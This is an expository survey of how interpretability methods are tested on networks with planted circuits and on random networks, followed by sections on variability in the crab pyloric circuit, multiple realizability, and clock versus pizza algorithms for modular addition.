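A method therefore has a definite right answer to find, one MLP layer feeding one attention head, but that answer is too easy to find. Most weights and activities in a compiled network are exactly zero, so a method could do well just by picking out the nonzero parts. Trained networks use nearly all their weights and may store several properties along overlapping directions, while Tracr keeps every variable separate. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and the compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and overlapped the less important ones. But compression leaves the structure unchanged, and components that were entirely zero stay that way.

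### Training a network to hold a chosen circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses the compiled network as a template and trains a new network to do the same computation in the same places. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, some of which play no part in the computation.

The training uses swaps, known as interchange interventions, because a network rewarded only for correct answers could reach them in some other way than the program does. For example, while the network processes "xacx", we replace the activity of its MLP layer with that layer's activity for "axxa". The same swap in the program changes the marks to 0, 1, 1, 0 and the shares to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The training penalises the network unless its output changes in the same way.

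An earlier version of this training used only swaps of that sort, and Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. They added a second penalty for cases where swapping the activity of a component with no role in the program changes the answer. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both tests every time on held-out inputs. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. The full collection has 86 networks, all but one based on compiled programs.

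Replacing a component's activity with its average had an effect only for components in the planted circuit, but setting it to zero sometimes had an effect for components outside the circuit too. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the planted circuits are not entirely accurate, though many researchers distrust zeroing anyway, since zero may be a value the component never takes.

Planting also fails often. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to 30 further programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile. The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 of the existing networks because their circuits duplicated those of eight others.

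### How well methods recover a planted circuit

A circuit-discovery method takes a network and a task and returns the connections it identifies as important. ACDC, one of the best known, removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every removal at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between two inputs. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off parts of the network while preserving its behaviour.

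The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Tan and colleagues reran these methods on 16 networks with planted circuits. They also asked a harder question, which was how good each circuit was when the method could keep no more connections than the true circuit has. Precision is the share of the kept connections that are correct, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method kept. These are the medians:

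| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Even the best methods missed about two fifths of the circuit, despite an AUROC of 0.98. Both results are possible because true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of the connections. For example, if a network has 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks eight wrong connections first and then all 15 right ones, its AUROC is 1 − 8/247, or about 0.97, but only seven of its top 15 connections are correct.

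The methods' ranking depends on the details of the test. ACDC loses its lead to EAP-IG when the AUROC is calculated from ten fixed circuit sizes, as Tan and colleagues prefer. Gupta and colleagues found plain EAP clearly worse than ACDC on the original InterpBench networks, but in this test EAP recovered slightly more of the circuit. Tan and colleagues also trained a network on known circuits to recognise the connections of new ones. About half of the connections it kept were correct (0.534), no better than with ACDC or EAP.

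Ordinarily trained networks have no known circuit, so researchers score methods on them by faithfulness, which is how well the network still does the task when everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on that benchmark, describes the score as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Attribution methods (such as EAP) and trained masks did best in the original comparison, and competitors later improved on them by combining several methods.

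Tests on planted circuits show that a method can find a faithful circuit that is not the correct one. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, subnetwork probing on connections came second to ACDC at keeping the network's behaviour close to the original, with an average gap of 0.047 against 0.043. But when it kept as many connections as the true circuit has, only half of them were correct.

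### How well sparse autoencoders recover planted features

InterpBench is a poor test for sparse autoencoders because each of its networks does one small task and so has few features. Researchers instead test them on artificial activity, which they generate by adding up feature directions they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a real network.

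When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in language models, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. The features they found were nearly all among the most frequent. The most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations here, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the activity while missing most of the features.

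These numbers depend on how many features there are per dimension. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that an ordinary autoencoder recovered planted features almost perfectly when there were 512 of them in 256 dimensions, or two per dimension, and the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because autoencoders for language models are about that large, but nobody knows how many features a language model has.

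In Korznikov and colleagues' data, each feature is also active independently of the others, whereas features in real networks are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, add correlations and hierarchies, and still find that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data, with 16,384 planted features, to check whether the scores that people use on language models reflect how well an autoencoder recovers the true features. It measures recovery by whether the learned directions match the planted ones and whether each learned feature is active on the same inputs as a planted one.

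Mueller and colleagues test whether a method can isolate a variable that a trained language model uses, by changing that variable and checking that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. The best method, distributed alignment search, has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because the researcher chooses the variable and trains the method to find directions that carry it.

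### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues asked what an autoencoder finds in a network that has learned nothing. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except in the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output);
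- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise for each token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and judged from the description whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. The feature's score is the AUROC of these judgements.

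The control scored near chance. The random networks scored about as well as the trained ones in the larger models, but noticeably worse in the smallest. On standard measures of reconstruction, the random networks were also much closer to the trained ones than to the control.

A random network can produce interpretable features because the text itself has structure. Suppose the input is x = D z, where z lists which of many possible properties are present and is mostly zeros. A random layer of weights W turns this into

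W x = (W D) z.

A linear layer changes the directions but not the sparse list z, so an autoencoder can still be used to look for it. Real layers are not linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random non-linear layers preserved this sparse structure and might even strengthen it. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features score well because they are easy to describe.

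Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random models that the average score does not capture. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded consistently to many different words. In random models most features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

Two earlier studies had found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found one in interpretability scores for single-layer transformers, which fits the gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare in the way that most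 words are, so the input gives a random network less structure to pass on. An autoencoder that finds structure in a random network is working correctly, because the network preserves the structure of its input, but this means that a high score can't show whether training put the feature there.

The experiment therefore undermines any argument that a high average score is evidence of a learned computation. It doesn't show that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned, and Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming this. It also doesn't weaken the evidence from tests in which deleting features makes a model's predictions worse. A random network can't serve as a control for those tests because its predictions are already very poor.

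Korznikov and colleagues therefore randomised the autoencoder and left the language model as it was. Their most successful baseline started with random feature directions and let each turn by at most 37 degrees during training. It nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying a concept from one feature (0.69 against 0.72). It also matched them on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), a test in which changing features should, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

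However, 37 degrees is a lot of freedom, enough for a direction to gain a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. When the directions could not move, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions therefore helps, but limited adjustments to random ones achieve most of the benefit on these tests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of autoencoders.

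These controls also weaken a common reply to the microprocessor study. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that the chip was a misleading test because engineers designed its levels separately, each hiding its details from the next. Brains and trained networks adjust all their parts gradually towards better performance, which ties the parts more closely to the outside world. The essay cites as evidence that researchers find far more interpretable units in language models than in a chip, but some of that interpretability would be there without any training. Its other evidence, that researchers can steer a model by changing its features, is stronger, although Korznikov and colleagues' editing results suggest it needs a baseline too.

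### What a planted circuit leaves untested

The essay's complaint about the chip also applies to planted circuits, because a person wrote the program before the network existed. The program's steps correspond to whole attention heads and MLP layers, the same components that circuit-discovery methods search among. A network that develops its own algorithm need not follow those boundaries. It might spread one step over parts of several heads and use the same heads for thousands of other tasks. A method that recovers every planted circuit could still fail on such a network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that other researchers also worry that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

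Failure on planted circuits should be more informative than success. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, because a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large model. But they noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and this may have hurt gradient-based methods. Some failures may therefore come from the way the circuits were planted.

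Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. They could cut each method's list of connections to the size of the true circuit only because they knew that size. Someone studying a language model does not know it, and usually chooses the cut-off by checking how much of the behaviour survives. In the planted networks, subnetwork probing did well on that check even though half of the connections it selected were wrong.

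## One rhythm from many circuits in the crab stomach ganglion

When researchers plant a circuit in an artificial network, they know the one right answer a method should find. In living nervous systems, the circuit behind a behavior may differ even among animals that behave alike. Much of the evidence for this comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Experimenters can remove it from the animal, keep it alive in a dish and identify the same types of cell in every specimen. In the dish it still produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of bursts that would normally move the rear part of the stomach.

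### How the rhythm arises

Three cells, the anterior burster (AB) and two pyloric dilators (PD), form the pacemaker of the rhythm. They are electrically connected, so they fire bursts of spikes together. Each burst inhibits the lateral pyloric cell (LP) and several pyloric cells (PY). Release from this inhibition makes LP and PY fire bursts of their own, an effect called rebound. LP recovers before PY, and then the pacemaker fires again.

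LP recovers first because the pacemaker acts through two kinds of synapse. AB's glutamate synapses act quickly, while PD's acetylcholine synapses fade slowly. Experiments suggest LP receives mostly the fast inhibition and PY mostly the slow. LP also inhibits the PD cells, and LP and PY inhibit each other.

In recordings from 99 lobsters, an average cycle lasted 1.51 seconds. The averages for each type of cell, counted from the start of the PD burst, were:

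| Cell type | Burst starts (seconds) | Burst ends (seconds) | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0.58 | 39% |
| LP | 0.80 | 1.20 | 26% |
| PY | 1.14 | 1.67 | 35% |

The PY burst therefore runs slightly past the start of the next cycle.

The timing depends on conductances, which measure how easily current flows. A neuron's membrane contains several types of channel, and each type lets particular ions through under particular conditions. A cell with more sodium channels, for example, has a higher maximal sodium conductance. Synapses have conductances too. A standard model of the current through a synapse is

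I = g s (V − E),

where g is the strength of the synapse, s is how far it is open at the moment (from 0 to 1), V is the voltage of the receiving cell and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls that cell. If V is −50 millivolts and E is −70, a fully open synapse of 100 nanosiemens (nS) passes a current of 2 nanoamperes, and one of 3 nS passes only 0.06.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

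In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set these conductances. They simulated a simplified circuit of three cells, one standing for the whole pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY cells. Each cell had eight membrane conductances. From an existing collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY that behaved like real cells cut off from the circuit.

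Seven synapses joined the three cells. Each could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS, and the three onto PY could also be set to 1 nS. Combined with the different versions of the cells, these options gave 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and classifying them all took several months on a computer cluster.

About 20% of the circuits, or 4,047,375, fired in the right order, with LP starting and stopping before PY and a pause between the pacemaker's burst and LP's. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, and kept only the circuits in which every feature lay within two standard deviations of the average for the 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

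The circuits that passed were very different from one another and included all 150 combinations of the model cells. Six of the seven synapses took every strength on the list, including zero, so a circuit could pass with any one of them missing. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the passing circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

A tolerance of two standard deviations is fairly loose, so the researchers also chose one fast, one medium and one slow rhythm and looked for circuits that came within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, respectively. Some synapses had a narrower range of strengths in these circuits, but most still covered the whole range. The choice of pacemaker cell was more constrained, because it largely determined the speed of the rhythm.

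Synaptic strengths alone often didn't explain what a circuit did. Circuits with identical synapses but different cells could produce a normal rhythm, an irregular one, or one with LP and PY in the wrong order. Some circuits with the wrong order had a clear cause, because LP received strong slow inhibition and PY received strong fast inhibition. In many others, the researchers found no obvious explanation in the parameters.

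These results come from a model that Prinz and colleagues call semi-realistic. They had selected LP and PY cells that rebound from inhibition, PY more slowly than LP, so part of the mechanism was built in before they varied the synapses. They also tested each circuit under only one set of conditions. In an animal, chemical signals from elsewhere in the nervous system constantly alter the ganglion, and fewer combinations of parameters might work if the circuit also had to function under their influence. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich examined the conclusion that circuits are built with widely varying parameters, and discussed whether a database of simulations can adequately settle the question.

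### Variation in real animals

Measurements from crabs support the conclusion, but they show much less variation than the model allowed. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, Marder (2023) reports that studies measuring conductances and the activity of channel genes in identified cells found that each parameter varies two- to six-fold between animals. In the model, some synapses could vary more than thirty-fold or be absent. Either the model accepts combinations that would fail in a real animal, or animals use only part of the range that would work.

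The rhythm also varies from crab to crab. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, compared 346 crab ganglia under normal laboratory conditions. For each measure of the rhythm, the standard deviation across animals was about a tenth of the mean. The rhythm varied more between animals than within one animal over time, so each crab has a slightly different rhythm.

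If parameters vary this much, averaging them can be misleading. Researchers often model a cell by measuring each conductance in several animals and using the means. Marder describes a test of this procedure on 2,000 model neurons with randomly varied conductances. Of these, 164 fired a single spike in each burst, but a model built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst.

According to *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002), the averaged model failed because the working combinations of conductances fill a strongly curved region that does not contain its own mean. Suppose a cell works whenever the product of two conductances is between 3.5 and 4.5. Cells with conductances of 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or 4 and 1 all work. Averaging them gives a cell with both conductances at about 2.33, which fails because their product is 5.4. Each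 conductance varies fourfold among the working cells, but whether a cell works depends on the combination, and averaging each conductance separately does not preserve it.

Averages can mislead in ablation experiments for the same reason. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, imagines blocking one type of potassium channel in several animals. The block would weaken the rhythm in some circuits but do nothing in a circuit that barely uses that channel. An experimenter who reported the average effect might describe a role that the channel doesn't have in any single animal.

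### Which combinations work

Prinz and colleagues could test only a few versions of each cell. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020), Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues let all 31 conductances vary, 24 in the membranes and seven in the synapses. They simulated many circuits with randomly chosen conductances and trained an artificial network to infer from a rhythm's features which conductances could have produced it. Given 18 features of a rhythm recorded from a crab, the network returned a posterior distribution, which assigns high probability to combinations of conductances that fit both the recording and prior assumptions about plausible values.

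As in the earlier study, many of the conductances could vary widely. But the rhythm depended on their combination. When Gonçalves and colleagues drew each conductance separately from its own range of plausible values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

This tuning was hard to see in pairs of conductances, because almost any two were only weakly correlated across all the plausible circuits. When the researchers fixed 29 of the conductances and varied the remaining two, only a narrow range worked, and the two were often strongly correlated. To see how both can be true, suppose 31 numbers vary freely except that they must add up to a fixed total. Any two of them then have a correlation of only −1/30, or about −0.03. Once the other 29 are fixed, raising one requires lowering the other by the same amount, so their correlation is −1. An experimenter who measured two conductances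 in many crabs might find almost no relationship, even if every crab depended on a relationship between them.

The strongest of these relationships were between conductances of the same cell, and some agree with experiments. For example, the model predicts that one potassium current rises together with I_H, a current that flows when the voltage is low. When experimenters made PD or LP cells produce more of that potassium channel, the cells also increased I_H. In the model, I_H can also compensate for a change in the strength of a synapse onto the same cell. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) investigated this kind of trade-off experimentally.

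Gonçalves and colleagues also took two circuits with very different conductances and nearly the same rhythm, and asked whether one could change into the other without losing the rhythm on the way. They found a path that preserved it. When they moved a circuit off the path in the direction that lowered the probability fastest, the rhythm soon broke down. So an animal could in principle drift far from its starting conductances, as long as it changed several of them together. But the path links only two circuits, and doesn't prove that all the working circuits form one connected region.

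In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) tested whether the rhythm depends more on the cells or on the connections between them. They built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but different conductances, and added a current controlled by chemical signals to each cell, so that each circuit had 27 membrane conductances and seven synaptic ones. They then multiplied either all the membrane conductances or all the synaptic ones by random factors, drawn from a range no wider than 0 to 2, and used a trained classifier to check whether the rhythm survived. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size of change. All 100 circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their membranes, although some circuits were more robust than others.

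This comparison is not quite even, because one kind of test altered 27 numbers at once and the other altered seven. A smaller test changed two conductances at a time in one of the circuits. The rhythm survived in 49 to 58% of the range tested for sodium and potassium conductances in the three cells, and in 62 to 94% for three pairs of synaptic conductances. This agrees with the larger comparison, but the gap was small in some cases, and sodium and potassium are the two largest membrane conductances.

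If the result holds more widely, it is a problem for fly simulations built from a connectome, because researchers have to guess or fit the properties of the cells. Shiu and colleagues, for instance, gave all the neurons in their fly model the same electrical properties. However, a crab's pacemaker bursts without any input, and circuits whose cells cannot do this may depend more on their wiring.

### Circuits that look alike until something disturbs them

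Crabs live in water that changes temperature, so their circuits have to work while every channel in them speeds up or slows down. The Q10 of a process is the factor by which it speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C, and for many biological processes it is between 1.5 and 4. From 7°C to 23°C, a process with a Q10 of 2 becomes about three times faster, and one with a Q10 of 4 about nine times faster. Two channels whose timing matched at 7°C could therefore be badly mismatched at 23°C.

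Yet the pyloric rhythm continues across this temperature range in nearly all crabs. It gets faster, but each type of cell still fires at the same point in the cycle. Random searches of model circuits rarely find conductances that produce this behavior. Marder concludes that evolution has selected sets of conductances that work together across temperatures, so real crabs can probably use fewer combinations than simulations at a single temperature suggest.

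At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, which experimenters call a crash. In recordings from five crabs kept in cold water and four kept in warm water, the irregular activity before and during the crash was different in every animal. The crash temperature also depends on the animal's past. In 2006 and 2016, the ganglia had fallen silent by 31°C, while in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, they still had strong rhythms at that temperature. At 11°C, the crabs from all four years looked normal.

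In a 2018 abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Marder reports that crabs cope remarkably well with large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but that extreme changes reveal the differences between their circuits. Exposure to high potassium can also change a circuit for many hours without visibly affecting its normal rhythm. The change shows up only when experimenters disturb the circuit again, so the same ganglion can produce the same rhythm at two different times but respond differently to the same disturbance.

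The crash is difficult to describe in terms of the rhythm. Cycle length and the position of each burst in the cycle summarise regular bursting well, but a silent LP has no position in the cycle. To describe failing circuits, Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues divided recordings of LP and PD from 426 crabs into 94,844 pieces of 20 seconds. They summarised the intervals between spikes in each piece and used an algorithm to arrange the pieces on a two-dimensional map, with similar firing patterns close together. The regular rhythm made up 57% of the pieces and formed one continuous region. The rest showed several other kinds of activity, such as regular PD bursts with a silent LP, or irregular spiking in both. The researchers assigned these labels by eye, but a different mapping algorithm gave a broadly similar arrangement.

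Warming a ganglion is like changing the weights in the two-unit networks, after which a summary's current value may no longer predict its later values. The crab results fit this. Within the ordinary range of temperatures, a researcher can roughly predict the rhythm from its present state and the temperature, without measuring any channels, but near the crash this no longer works. The sea temperature helps to predict when the ganglia will fail, but not which pattern a particular crab's ganglion will show as it fails.

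Filling in the missing information may not take a full list of conductances. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied 7,690 model circuits, each made of two cells that inhibit each other and take turns to burst. All the circuits kept the two cells almost exactly half a cycle apart, but their conductances differed. The researchers increased or decreased the membrane conductances and measured how far the timing shifted. For some of these disturbances, a combination of a few conductances predicted the response, even with the rest unknown. A useful description for a given disturbance might therefore consist of the rhythm and a few facts about the channels, although the facts needed could change with the disturbance.

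Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, studied this in a single model neuron in a bath of potassium. A bifurcation is a point at which a gradual change in conditions produces qualitatively different behaviour, such as a switch from silence to bursting. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations, varying the sodium, potassium and chloride conductances and the amount of potassium in the bath. At any one level of bath potassium, the conductances that produced a given pattern of activity formed compact regions with no separate clusters inside them.

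These regions changed with the potassium level. In one comparison of three neurons, two responded similarly to a current pulse at low potassium, and the third responded differently. At high potassium, the third neuron and one of the similar pair had the same type of bursting, while the other had a different type. As potassium rose, some neurons went through the same sequence of patterns but switched between them at different potassium levels.

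Increasing the chloride conductance delayed a switch the most, followed by increasing the potassium conductance. Cafaro and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of how important the channels are. Their model keeps the chloride concentration constant while potassium builds up outside the cell, which partly explains the result. They also studied one cell, not a circuit, so their findings support the crab experiments only by analogy.

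### Do different conductances count as different realizations?

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what follows when different physical systems do the same thing. In the 1967 paper that gave rise to the idea of multiple realizability, Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each mental state is identical to a type of brain state. If pain were a physical state of the brain, he reasoned, mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain would all have to share that state, which he thought very unlikely. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by how it connects inputs, other states and behaviour.

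Jerry Fodor drew a wider conclusion in his 1974 paper *Special Sciences*. Economics has laws about monetary exchange, but money can be coins, cheques or strings of shells. A physical description of all monetary exchanges would be a long list joined by "or", and physics has no laws about things grouped only by such a list. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have their own laws that physics cannot replace, even though every exchange and every thought is a physical event. He allowed these laws to have exceptions when the underlying physical parts behave in ways the higher-level science can't foresee.

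The pyloric rhythm looks like a good example for Fodor. Very different sets of conductances produce it, the rhythm has its own regularities, and a crash is the kind of exception to them that he had in mind. But philosophers who doubt that multiple realization is common would ask how similar the rhythms are and how much the circuits differ.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that many apparent cases of one function having different physical bases come from describing the function in less detail than the brain. Someone might describe hunger so broadly that an octopus and a human both have it, and then describe their brains so finely that no two match. If both descriptions were equally detailed, the mismatch might disappear. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human brains from monkey brains, and give the same name to corresponding areas in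 different individuals, which wouldn't work if similar functions had unrelated physical bases.

The objection has some force here. "PD, then LP, then PY" is a coarse description, while a table of conductances in nanosiemens is a very fine one. At a coarser level the circuits are alike, because in each one a pacemaker inhibits two followers that rebound at different speeds. Tightening the description of the rhythm also cut the number of matching circuits from about four million to a few hundred for each example. Yet among circuits that agreed within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses could still be absent or have a strength of 100 nS. One has to disturb those circuits to tell them apart. This matters particularly for Putnam's version, because his functional states include how a system would respond to other inputs. If heat counts as an input, two crabs whose rhythms match at 11°C but crash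 differently when heated are not in the same functional state.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter standard in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems must belong to the same kind in one science and to different kinds in another. The differences between them must contribute to what they have in common and exceed the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind. In an earlier example of Shapiro's, two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, are not different realizations, because both metals do the job by being rigid. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings are better candidates, because they pull the cork by different mechanisms.

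By this standard, most of the variation in the crab doesn't qualify. Neuroscientists classify the cells in every animal into the same types, such as LP and PD, and these cells have the same kinds of channel and synapse. The animals differ in how much of each they have. Some of this variation also corresponds directly to differences in the rhythm, as when a slower pacemaker produces a slower cycle, which is ordinary variation among pyloric rhythms.

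In 2013, Kenneth Aizawa defended a more generous view, that a property is multiply realized whenever changes in one underlying quantity make up for changes in another. For example, a wire's resistance stays the same if its length and cross-section both double. The crab's conductances compensate for one another similarly, so they would count as multiple realization on Aizawa's view. But such cases give little support to Fodor's conclusion, because one formula covers all the wires with a given resistance. Fodor needs cases where the lower-level science can only list the different realizations.

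It isn't clear which of these the working circuits resemble. The path Gonçalves and colleagues found suggests that one set of relationships may cover many of the circuits, as does the way pairs of conductances often compensate identically whatever the values of the other conductances. But when an algorithm plotted the conductances of the 100 circuits built by Fournier and colleagues in two dimensions, the circuits fell into several clusters. These clusters may be misleading, because such plots can exaggerate clustering and the circuits came from a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly modifying and selecting candidates. When Gonçalves and colleagues tried this type of search on a single neuron, it found only small parts of the full range of solutions.

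The best case for a real difference in kind is how LP's burst ends. Prinz and colleagues used some LP cells that stopped firing by themselves after a strong inhibition, and others that kept firing until the next inhibition arrived. Both kinds occurred in circuits with a normal rhythm. LP's own currents can end the burst in some of these circuits, while others need an outside signal, which is closer to a difference in mechanism than a difference in material. An experimenter could test for the same difference in crabs by blocking the inhibition from PY, delaying the pacemaker's next burst, and checking whether LP stops on its own in some animals but not in others.

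## Trained networks that do the same task in different ways

Crab ganglia that produce the same rhythm differ in their conductances, but they all contain the same types of cell. Artificial networks allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can train one design many times from different random weights and then inspect every part of every copy. Many interpretability researchers hope that the universality hypothesis is true, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. If it is, we can learn something about other networks by explaining one small network, but otherwise someone may have to explain each network separately.

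### Two ways to add on a circle

The most studied test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how one such network did this. It places each number t on a circle, at an angle of 360° × kt/59 for some whole number k. If a, b and a candidate answer c have the angles α, β and γ, the network combines the first two using

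cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar formula for the sine. It then gives c the score cos(α + β − γ), which is highest for the right answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and a transformer can use its attention layer for that.

They also trained a version with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input and so cannot multiply in this way. It still learned the task, using what they call the pizza algorithm. This algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find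 the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, which is where the name comes from. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the calculation needs absolute values. Units that turn negative numbers into zero can compute these easily, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

The pizza score for c is

|cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ).

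The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, and it is the algorithm's weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre and the network can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of k. The three main circles in the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues dissected had k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first circle, where they are almost opposite, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. With only one circle left in place, the network was right 32.8% of the time, and with three, 91.4%. Three more circles, which work best for the pairs that the main ones handle badly, brought accuracy to 100%.

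Both networks solved the task perfectly, so their accuracy could not tell them apart. Two other measurements could:

| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the output's sensitivity to a and its sensitivity to b | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Variation in the right answer's score that remains when a − b is fixed, as a share of all variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |

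Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm is equally sensitive to both points and gives a score that depends on the distance between them, because it uses only their sum.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to use clocks on some circles and pizzas on others. But these two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

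### Are the clock and the pizza the same algorithm?

Two later papers by an overlapping group argue that the networks have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The networks use the circles to narrow down the answer in a similar but approximate way. On a single clock circle with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.994. If the network adds the clock scores from circles with k = 17, 3 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and its neighbour scores 0.69.

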